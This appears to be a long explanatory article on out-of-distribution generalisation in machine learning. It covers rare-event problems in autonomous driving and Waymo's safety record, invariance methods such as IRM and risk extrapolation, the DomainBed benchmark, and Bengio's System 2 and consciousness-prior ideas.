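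The effect of the weights can take a long time to disappear. When a language model was trained to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle. Engineers normally stop after three or four, when weights would still make a difference. A penalty on large parameters also preserves some of the weights' influence, because it stops the scores from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfactory, since a weight's effect then depends on an unrelated setting that nobody has a principled way to choose. Xu, Ye and Ruan later worked out a theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods in which a network learns the weights during training. Upweighting worked on Waterbirds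 in the comparison above, where Sagawa and colleagues had tuned both the penalty and the stopping time.

### The curse of rarity in driving

Liu and Feng (2022) use a figure of about 1.9 crashes per million miles for American drivers in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Events this rare barely affect an average, as the last section explained. Liu and Feng add that such events also make each training step unreliable.

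At each step, the training algorithm averages over a sample of driving to estimate how it should change the network's parameters. Liu and Feng divide driving into ordinary moments, whose contributions to this estimate average out to zero, and safety-critical moments, which carry the useful information. Individual ordinary moments still push the parameters one way or another, and that adds noise. Let ρ be the share of moments that are critical. Liu and Feng prove that

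variance using all moments ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with the ordinary moments' contributions set to zero

If one moment in a million is critical, the algorithm needs at least a million times as many samples to reach the same precision. The proof assumes that ordinary moments influence training as strongly, on average, as critical ones. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. The algorithm probably needs fewer extra samples later, as the network learns to handle ordinary driving.

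Training on critical moments alone is difficult because it is hard to say which moments are critical. The network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what prevented a crash, and even in a recording of a crash the first minute may be ordinary. Companies also face what Liu and Feng call the "dilemma zone", in which they can't put large fleets on the road until the cars are safe, and can't collect enough dangerous moments without large fleets. Cars with human drivers can provide some of this data, since Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million reported crashes. Tesla, for instance, searches data from its customers' cars for situations that its software couldn't have handled properly. But people drive differently from automated cars, so they get into different kinds of trouble.

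A simulator can make rare events happen more often. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in a million miles on real roads. A simulator can make this happen once in 100 miles and count each resulting crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still right on average but takes far fewer simulated miles to obtain. The simulator can also supply training examples, including situations missing from every recording, which reweighting existing data cannot provide.

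Simulated examples are only as good as the simulator, though. Liu and Feng point out that an error of 1 in 10,000 in the modelled behaviour of other drivers would be harmless for most purposes, but it is 100 times the frequency of a one-in-a-million event. The noise in these estimates can also grow exponentially with the number of things that vary, such as vehicles, weather and road layout. In 2022, most tests of this kind could handle only simple scenes. A car trained in simulation faces another change of distribution when it drives on a real road.

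Liu and Feng's last suggestion, which is close to Bengio's own programme, is a system that could reason from ordinary driving to dangerous situations. People drive tolerably well with little experience of danger, so such a system would need neither huge datasets nor perfect simulators. Liu and Feng present this as a goal for future systems rather than a method.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

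Rarity also makes safety hard to measure. If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3. So if an event hasn't happened in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this.

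Real cars will sometimes be involved in deaths, and measuring their death rate takes many more miles. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to record about 96 deaths. This would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Injuries are easier to measure because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers.

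The 3/n rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk. A software update or a new type of road can change the risk, and then the earlier miles may be of little use for estimating it.

### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven far enough to make some of these comparisons. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. They were involved in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

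The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that threshold applies to miles without any deaths, and the published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. The improvement also varies by crash type. The cars were in 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with the 404 Waymo expected from human drivers. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

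The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, also found a large difference between Waymo and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures show a much larger reduction in San Francisco than in the other two cities, with 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, because the institute measured crash rates and Waymo measured injury rates, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on the measure.

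These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system based on learning can't drive safely in a varied world, but they come from a restricted part of that world. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways from the human crash rates, and the cars had trouble on freeways.

Waymo began taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025. Sataua (2026) describes what followed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. After incidents in May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back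 traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, but the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

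Freeway closures are rare, so even a serious weakness in handling them would hardly change a crash rate based mostly on city driving. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake together, a risk that human drivers don't pose in the same way. The problem came back after Waymo tried to correct it, so fixing the known incidents wasn't enough. It's less clear whether more training examples would have helped, because the fault could lie in the maps, the sensors or how the car plans its route.

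Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so earlier versions of the system drove many of the miles in its record. He also pointed out that remote staff can help a car in difficulty, so the record doesn't only reflect what the cars can do on their own.

### Moving between hospitals

A medical case can be common worldwide but rare or absent in one hospital's records. Bengio worked on this problem with Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021) in *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one, PadChest, from Spain. The network had to detect four conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. In each experiment, the researchers trained it on two collections, used a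 third to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the fourth.

The usual approach is to merge the training collections and draw each batch of images at random. Tetteh and colleagues instead drew images from both collections at every step, calculated a separate loss for each collection and added the two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC on the unseen collection, averaged over six combinations of collections, rose from 0.82 with random batches to 0.86 with balanced ones.

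Balanced batches did better in five of the six combinations, and the two methods tied at 0.89 in the sixth. The reason for such a large gain is unclear, because the two training collections were the same size and a random batch of 64 would usually contain between 28 and 36 images from each. Tetteh and colleagues suggest that even this imbalance biases the network towards one source. Summing two losses may also have changed the training in other ways.

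For comparison, they tested an existing model that had trained on eight collections, including all four of theirs, and it scored 0.88. The gap between 0.88 and 0.82 gives a rough idea of how far a model's score drops on images from an unfamiliar source, though the existing model also had far more training data. Networks trained elsewhere with random batches scored only 0.74 and 0.76 on the American collection ChestX-ray8. Much of that low performance seems to come from the collection itself rather than from a failure to generalise, perhaps because its images are harder to read or its labels less reliable, since even the existing model, which had trained on images from that collection, scored only 0.82 on it.

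The hardest hospital to transfer a model to may depend on the task. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) used PadChest as its test collection partly because earlier work had found it the hardest. But for the four conditions Tetteh and colleagues studied, PadChest was among the easiest, with an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 after balanced training.

Balanced sampling ensures that the network learns from both hospitals at every step, but the network can still use the hospital itself as a shortcut, as the pneumonia detector in the last section did.

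## Can training in several environments teach a network what stays the same?

Balanced sampling uses the record of which hospital each X-ray came from only to keep the numbers even. The same record can also help identify which features are reliable. If a metal token predicts pneumonia strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, that difference is a reason to ignore the token. Invariance methods treat each source of data as an environment and try to keep only the features whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment. Researchers hope these features are causes of the answer, since causal mechanisms tend to stay the same when other things change.

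The best-known method comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that engineers usually shuffle data from all sources together before training, which destroys the information about how the sources differ. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Pasture is a good clue in both countries, but not equally good, and a network can learn this difference only if engineers keep the two sets of photographs separate.

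### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with three numbers. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus a little more noise. In the first environment X₁ and the noise in Y both have a variance of 10, and in the second both have a variance of 20. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs is

first environment: 0.09 × X₁ + 0.91 × X₂
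second environment: 0.05 × X₁ + 0.95 × X₂

The weights differ between the two environments, so this rule is not invariant. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both environments. This prediction is less accurate in training, but it still works if someone intervenes and sets X₂ to a million.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for rules of this kind. It splits the network into a part Φ, which turns the input into features, and a part w, which turns the features into an answer. Write R_e for the average loss in environment e. The objective is

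minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w applied to Φ) over all training environments
subject to: in every environment, no other w would do better on top of the same Φ

Without the second line, this is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. The second line rules out X₂, because the best way to use it changes from one environment to the next.

Solving this exactly is very hard, since checking the second line means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

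minimise over Φ: the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the score itself and w is a dummy number that multiplies every score. If the slope isn't zero in some environment, scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss there, so the network is underconfident or overconfident in that environment. The setting λ determines how heavily training penalises a nonzero slope.

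### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as below 5 or not. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so predicting from a digit's shape is correct 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but only 10% in the test environment.

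A network that uses only colour is right in 85% of the training cases, so it learns to give odds of 85 to 15. Those odds are too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, so the slopes in the formula are about +0.087 and −0.087. For a network that uses shape, odds of 75 to 25 are correct in both environments, so both slopes are zero. However, colour gives a lower average loss, about 0.42 compared with 0.56 for shape. The penalty outweighs this advantage only if λ is above about 19, so with a much smaller λ the network will still learn colour.

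The table gives the scores, including those for the methods in the next section. The first two rows follow from how the researchers built the data.

| Strategy | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Risk extrapolation, variance form | 71.5% | 68.7% |
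| Risk extrapolation, minimax form | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) comes within about 6 percentage points of the accuracy of a network trained on images without colour. But the researchers chose IRM's settings using data from the test environment, which an engineer would not normally have.

### Risk extrapolation

Group DRO fails on the coloured digits because it only protects against mixtures of the training environments. In any mixture of the two, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, and throughout that range colour predicts the label better than shape does.

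Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, allow the weights in the mixture to be negative, as long as they add up to 1. With a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second, colour agrees with the label 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10% of the time. That is exactly the test environment, which neither training environment resembles. This is the minimax form of the method, and it trains for the worst such combination within a chosen limit. Krueger and colleagues found a simpler form more stable:

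minimise: the sum of R_e over all environments + β × (the variance of the R_e)

A network that relies on colour has a loss of about 0.51 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second. One that relies on shape has a loss of 0.56 in both, so the method favours shape when β is large enough. The method can therefore make a network worse in its best environment, but this can help when the environment changes.

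Risk extrapolation also performs better than IRM when the mix of inputs differs between environments. Krueger and colleagues made some digits, or some shades of a colour, more common in one training environment than in the other, and tried 340 combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At the severe levels they highlight, IRM did no better than guessing in any trial, while risk extrapolation beat guessing in only 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the type of imbalance.

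Risk extrapolation works less well when some environments are harder than others. If one hospital's scans are blurred, the loss there will be higher whichever features the network uses, and the network can equalise the losses only by predicting worse at the other hospitals. IRM doesn't have this problem, and it did better than risk extrapolation in tests where the amount of noise varied.

### How many environments are enough?

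Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that a combination of unstable features can look stable. Suppose that the greenness and brightness of the background both help to identify cows, with average strengths of 1 and 3 in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second. Neither feature is stable, but 2 × greenness + brightness has a strength of 5 in both environments. If the noise is also the same, the best way to use this combination is identical in both, so it satisfies IRM's condition although it describes only the background. It also lowers the training loss, so IRM will use it. A third environment with strengths of 4 and 4 would show that the combination is unstable, because its strength there is 12.

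Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear models with bell-shaped noise, IRM's best solution uses only invariant features if there are more training environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies on unstable ones. The coloured digits have one unstable feature and two environments, which may partly explain why IRM does well on them. Photographs could have thousands of unstable features, but few datasets have more than a handful of environments.

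The result for non-linear networks is worse. The proof constructs a network that uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training environments, and all features elsewhere. IRM's penalty on this network is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the network behaves like an ordinarily trained one, and if the correlations reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. This resembles the "saferous" systems discussed earlier, which are safe only while some condition from training holds. The proof shows that such a network exists and scores well, not that training would find it. It also applies to risk extrapolation and several related methods.

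### When the shape settles the answer

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, including Bengio, 2021) shows that IRM can fail in a different way when shape alone determines the label. This is the case in most real image collections. A person looked at the animal and wrote "cow", so the animal's shape determines the label and the background adds no further information about it. In the coloured digits, colour does contain information that shape lacks, because the researchers who made them flipped some labels at random and then chose the colour to match the flipped label.

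Let shape be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let background be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A classifier computes

score = a × shape + b × background

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. Whenever a is larger than the size of b, the shape decides and every training photograph comes out right, however often cows stand on grass. A classifier with a = 1 and b = 0.9 makes no errors in any environment, just like one with b = 0. If the loss simply counts errors, both satisfy IRM's condition, and adding more environments, even infinitely many, doesn't separate them.

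The difference is harmless as long as the test backgrounds also occurred in training. But suppose a cow stands in a harsher desert than any in the training data, with a background value of −2. The classifier with b = 0.9 gives it a score of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and classifies it as a camel.

Ahuja and colleagues turn this into conditions on how much the features at test must overlap with those in training. If every combination of shape and background at test also occurred in training, ordinary training and IRM both generalise, even if the classifier uses the background. If the shapes are familiar but the backgrounds are new, both methods fail. If the shapes can be new, no algorithm can guarantee success. This last result assumes a clear gap between the two classes. Labels show only which side of the boundary an example falls on, so many boundaries fit the training data but classify animals unlike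 any in it differently. Predicting a number is easier in this respect because the training data can determine the slope of a line, which then extends to new values.

For the case with familiar shapes and new backgrounds, they add a compression term based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a network should keep only as much information about its input as it needs to predict the answer. The amount it keeps is measured by entropy. In the example above, with cows and camels equally common, keeping shape alone takes 1 bit. If the background matches the shape 90% of the time, keeping both takes about 1.47 bits. Keeping the background alone also takes 1 bit, but predicting from it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Shape alone is therefore the smallest set of features that allows the network to predict without errors.

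Compression can also mislead. Suppose the answer depends on two features jointly, each as random as a coin toss, while a single spurious feature predicts it slightly better in training. Keeping the two real features takes 2 bits and the spurious one takes 1, so compression favours the spurious one. Here the invariance condition is needed to exclude it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore use both:

minimise over Φ: the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² + γ × variance of Φ ]

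The variance replaces entropy, which is hard to compute, because a low variance limits how high the entropy can be. The new term closely resembles spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores that Bengio and others had proposed to counter gradient starvation. The new term also speeds up learning. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that compression can cut the weight on the background to 0.1% of the weight on shape, while ordinary training for the same time leaves it at 9% or more.

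They prove that the combined method works both when the shape settles the answer and when it doesn't, but only for linear models and under further assumptions about how the spurious features arise. The experiments were less clear-cut:

| Accuracy at test | Ordinary training | Compression only | IRM | IRM and compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coloured digits | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
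| Coloured digits where shape settles the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Wild animals at a new camera location | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on new background colours | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

In the lower three rows, where the labels come from the object itself, compression helped more than invariance did, as the theory predicts. But on the second version of the digits, compression closed less than a third of the gap to the 99.0% scored by a network trained on randomly coloured images. On the original digits, compression scored 50.2%, which is no better than guessing.

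Results on the original digits also depend heavily on tuning. The figures in the first row come from settings chosen with test data. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings with data from the training environments instead, all four methods scored below 20%.

They recommend the combined method when engineers don't know whether the shape settles the answer, but one of their tests counts against this. On an artificial version of the cow and camel problem, the combined method had no errors with three training environments. With six, its error rate was 43%, compared with 2% for compression alone. They did no tuning in cases like the fourth row, and think better tuning might help the combined method there.

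### DomainBed

The most influential evidence against these methods came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's inventors. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a set of tests that compares methods under identical conditions. The first version compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets. One of these datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained each network on all but one of a dataset's environments and tested it on the one left out. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

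With settings chosen using data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method averaged 67.2%. Krueger and colleagues later tested risk extrapolation on four of the datasets, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary training on each.

Ordinary training did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work, tuned it carefully and varied the training images by cropping them and changing their colours. It reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best specialised method published before. They note that some of the specialised methods might also improve with the same treatment.

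Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Their results on the coloured digits, averaged over all three choices of test environment, show why tuning matters. With settings chosen on the training environments, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With settings chosen on the test environment, ordinary training scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. In the original set-up, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the training environments and shape only 75%, so an engineer who picks the λ with the best accuracy there will pick one that lets the network use colour.

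DomainBed is a weaker test of the invariance idea itself, because in six of its seven datasets the images look different across environments but the right label for an image probably doesn't change. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ordinary training would do well on such data, since people label the images by looking at them. Salaudeen and others later made a similar criticism of benchmarks whose shifts don't reverse a misleading correlation. So DomainBed gives a good reason not to use IRM on every problem, but the coloured digits suggest that IRM can help when a correlation reverses, though only if someone already has enough test data to set λ.

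### Replies, and the field in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers responded by proposing better objectives. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that one implementation of IRM ended with a loss of 0.69 on every classification task, in both training and testing. This is ln 2, the loss of a network that always gives two classes equal probability, so that implementation avoided the spurious feature only because it learned nothing. The paper's alternative reached a test loss of 0.29 on one version of the coloured digits, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an ideal model. Other successors to IRM match the slopes of the loss across environments, but *Moment Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that this doesn't guarantee a small loss in a new environment either.

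Choosing better environments may matter more than the objective. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding a third training environment to the coloured digits. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, accuracy in the reversed environment stayed far below accuracy in the others. Most of that gap disappeared when the correlation was also reversed in the added environment. Engineers can add such an environment only if they know which correlation might reverse and can find data in which it does.

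Since then, much of the field has moved to networks that start from very large and varied collections of images, commonly CLIP, a model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports results for five of the DomainBed datasets. A version of CLIP averaged 70.3% without further training and 74.3% after ordinary training. Ordinary training in the original DomainBed study averaged 63.8% on the same five, so a better starting point raised the average far more than any of the special methods did in 2020. The paper's own method, which combines models trained on different environments, added another 4.7 points. Special methods can therefore beat ordinary training by a useful margin, though *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ordinary training as hard to beat.

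It is less clear that CLIP is generalising to anything new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warned that a network's starting weights can leak information about the test environment, and the web contains many cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites evidence that such images are in CLIP's training data and argues that current tests may overstate how robust models like CLIP are. It also warns that simply applying older invariance methods to CLIP can make it forget much of what it has learned.

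Researchers now use IRM mainly as a baseline, for example in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026). They still use DomainBed's procedure and the information bottleneck, and *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses both.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested where CLIP's abilities come from by controlling which image styles and kinds of object were in the training data. Training on more varied styles improved performance on new styles, although the models still failed on some. Adding a style to the training data did not always help with objects that the models had never seen in that style. For example, a model trained on sketches of some objects and photographs of others could still have trouble with a sketch of something it had seen only in photographs.

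## How do people handle situations they have never met?

Invariance methods compare several sets of data to find what stays the same. In his other approach, Bengio starts from people and asks which assumptions about the world let them cope with something new.

Goyal and Bengio describe a driver going home from the office. The road is familiar, so the driver can chat with a passenger. When construction blocks the way, the driver has to look out for new information and think through what to do next, and may have to ask the passenger to be quiet.

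### Habit and deliberate thought

Psychologists call the first kind of driving habitual processing and the second controlled processing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a similar distinction between System 1 and System 2. Goyal and Bengio write that System 1 can respond in about a tenth of a second and uses many areas of the brain at once. System 2 usually takes seconds and works through a sequence of thoughts that the person can generally put into words.

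System 2 depends on fast unconscious processes. When the driver considers ways round the road block, these processes narrow the enormous number of possible routes to a few, and the driver thinks only about those. Words also stand for skills that nobody can explain, so people can plan a bicycle trip without being able to say how they keep their balance.

Practice moves skills from System 2 to System 1. Someone learning a foreign language first applies the rules of grammar one at a time, slowly and with effort. After enough practice they speak fluently and may even forget the rules. Goyal and Bengio explain this as a trade of flexibility for speed. A person can in principle use explicit rules to answer any question, including questions about actions nobody has taken, but finding the answer takes a long search. A habit produces the usual response at once. When a rule changes, as it does for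 the North American driver in London, the habit produces the wrong response and the driver has to go back to the slow search.

In the workshop talk *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) classified the deep learning of the time as System 1 and set System 2 as its future goal.

### Many specialists and one small channel

Bengio takes his account of how the brain handles unfamiliar situations from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. They compete for a small shared channel, the workspace, and attention selects the few items that get in. The brain then broadcasts those items to all the processes, which adjust in response and compete again.

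When someone drives, one specialist process might track the lines on the road while another adjusts the steering, and neither normally needs the workspace. If a child runs into the street, the process that detects this wins the competition, and its message overrides the driver's habits. In the AIhub conversation, Bengio put the time between updates at around half a second. Only a few items fit in the workspace at once, so a hard problem takes many updates. That would explain why deliberate thought is slow, and why the driver at the road block can't also hold a conversation.

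The channel could help in new situations because everything that passes through it needs a common format. Goyal and Bengio give the example of the message "there is a fire", which the processes that plan an escape can use whether it comes from smell or sight. In principle, any specialist can respond to any other, even if the two have never interacted.

The capacity limit has also drawn criticism. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* treats Baars's workspace as a passive store that holds information for a few seconds, and questions whether such a small store could help solve complex problems. Goyal and Bengio give the workspace a more active role, as a scratchpad the brain uses to work through a problem in several steps.

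### The consciousness prior

Bengio argues that evolution left people with such a narrow channel because a few variables at a time are often enough. He proposed applying this idea to machine learning in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), where "prior" means an assumption that a learner starts with. In the revised version of December 2019, he compares a conscious thought to a sentence. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few things, yet it makes a strong prediction that is nearly always right.

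If most knowledge of this kind comes in such small pieces, it forms a sparse factor graph. A factor is a table of weights showing how well the values of certain variables go together. The graph shows which variables share a factor, and it is sparse if each factor involves only a few of them.

Take ten yes-or-no facts about the drive home: snow, ice on the road, roadworks, a closed lane, rush hour, slow traffic, getting home late, a cold dinner, a talking passenger and a driver who replies. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a full joint table needs 1,024 probabilities. A sparse factor graph might use these seven tables instead:

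| Variables in the factor | Entries |
|---|---|
| Snow, ice | 4 |
| Roadworks, closed lane | 4 |
| Rush hour, closed lane, slow traffic | 8 |
| Ice, slow traffic | 4 |
| Slow traffic, home late | 4 |
| Home late, cold dinner | 4 |
| Closed lane, passenger talks, driver replies | 8 |
| Total | 36 |

The probability of any complete situation is the product of the seven matching entries, divided by a constant Z that makes all the probabilities add up to 1:

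P(situation) = (1/Z) × f₁(snow, ice) × f₂(roadworks, closed lane) × … × f₇(closed lane, passenger talks, driver replies)

Suppose the learner has records of 10,000 drives. The full table then has about ten drives per entry on average, but many entries will have none. The four-entry tables average 2,500 drives per entry, and the eight-entry tables average 1,250.

Suppose that snow and roadworks have never occurred together, because the crews in this town work only in summer. The combination appears in 256 of the 1,024 entries, and a full table filled in by counting gives each a probability of zero. A learner with the small tables knows from winter drives that snow brings ice and from summer drives that roadworks close lanes, so it can still conclude that the traffic will be slow and dinner cold. If the town later requires crews to keep every lane open, only the four numbers in the second table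 have to change.

The answer will be wrong if the graph leaves out a real connection. For example, crews might abandon the site and reopen the lane when it snows, but no table here links snow to lanes. Using fewer numbers also doesn't make every calculation easy. Z is a sum over all 1,024 situations, and with 100 variables nobody could compute such a sum by brute force. In Goyal and Bengio's account, habits replace this slow search.

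Some facts don't break into small pieces. If a lamp is wired to ten switches, each of which reverses it, someone who knows the positions of nine still can't tell whether the lamp is on. The problem becomes sparse only if the learner invents extra variables, such as whether an odd number of the switches checked so far are up. Goyal and Bengio note that people do something similar when they coin a new word for a change they can't explain with existing words.

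The choice of variables therefore matters. Three pixels of a photograph seldom predict a fourth well, whereas "ball" and "drop" strongly predict "fall". Bengio wants the prior to push a network towards variables that predict one another as these words do. He doesn't assume that the variables are independent, although much earlier work on abstract variables did. Ten independent yes-or-no variables would need only ten probabilities, but then the presence of snow would give no information about the presence of ice.

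### What Goyal and Bengio would build in

The consciousness prior is one of several inductive biases that Goyal and Bengio take from human thought. Each is meant to help with new situations in its own way:

| Assumption | What it should buy in a new situation |
|---|---|
| High-level variables correspond to words or phrases | A learner can pick up a new rule from one sentence |
| These variables act as causes and effects, through separate mechanisms | It can predict the results of actions that nobody has tried |
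| A change in distribution starts with a few variables or mechanisms | It has to relearn only those |
| Rules are general and apply to many objects | It can use an old rule on a new object |
| Each rule involves few variables | It needs fewer examples and can recombine what it knows |
| Some facts about the world are stable and others change | It can learn the changing facts fast and keep the stable ones |
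| Short causal chains connect the events that matter, even events far apart in time | It can trace a result back to the right earlier event |
| Context decides how to combine expectations with what the senses report | It can make sense of unclear input, as people do in a dark room |

Bengio illustrates the fourth with a made-up object called a "zog". Anyone told that a person dropped a zog will expect it to have fallen, provided it is something people can hold and drop.

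Goyal and Bengio consider building all of these biases into one system an open problem. They also expect a good bias to help less as the dataset grows, and the flaws in an imperfect one to become more visible. The fairest test of a bias is therefore a task with very few examples.

### Learning a made-up language

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, gave people such a task. They recruited 30 participants online in the United States and taught them a language of nonsense words whose meanings were rows of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour. If "dax" was red, "wif" green and "lug" blue, the other three words worked like this:

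- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates two colours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

Participants saw two examples of each of these words before the first tests. During study, the fourth colour word, "zup", appeared only on its own. It then appeared in every test instruction, so participants had to use it in a way they had never seen.

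Participants got 84.3% of the new instructions right when these used one function word, and 76.0% when they had to combine several. The longest test instructions had six words and three function words, one more of each than any study example, and participants still got 72.5% right. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks, as well as stages where participants hadn't learned the examples. With no exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%. Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, trained on the same 14 study instructions about 700 times, and none got more than 2.5% of the test instructions right.

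The participants had used language all their lives, though, while the networks started from random numbers. Lake and colleagues looked for the assumptions people brought to the task. In one follow-up, participants learned that "dax" meant red and had to guess the meaning of "zup" with only red and blue circles to choose from. Eighteen of the 22 answered with a single blue circle. In another, 29 people interpreted nonsense phrases without any examples, and 17 of them gave each word its own single colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

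Such assumptions speed up learning when they are right, but they also led participants to make mistakes. About a quarter of all errors in the main experiment came from translating word by word, as if "fep" stood for another colour. In instructions with "kiki", 23.3% of errors came from joining the parts without swapping them. The results support Goyal and Bengio's general claim that people learn quickly because of inductive biases. But the biases Lake and colleagues identified are mostly about how words map to meanings, and none is on Goyal and Bengio's list. The experiment also did not measure whether participants succeeded through deliberate thought.

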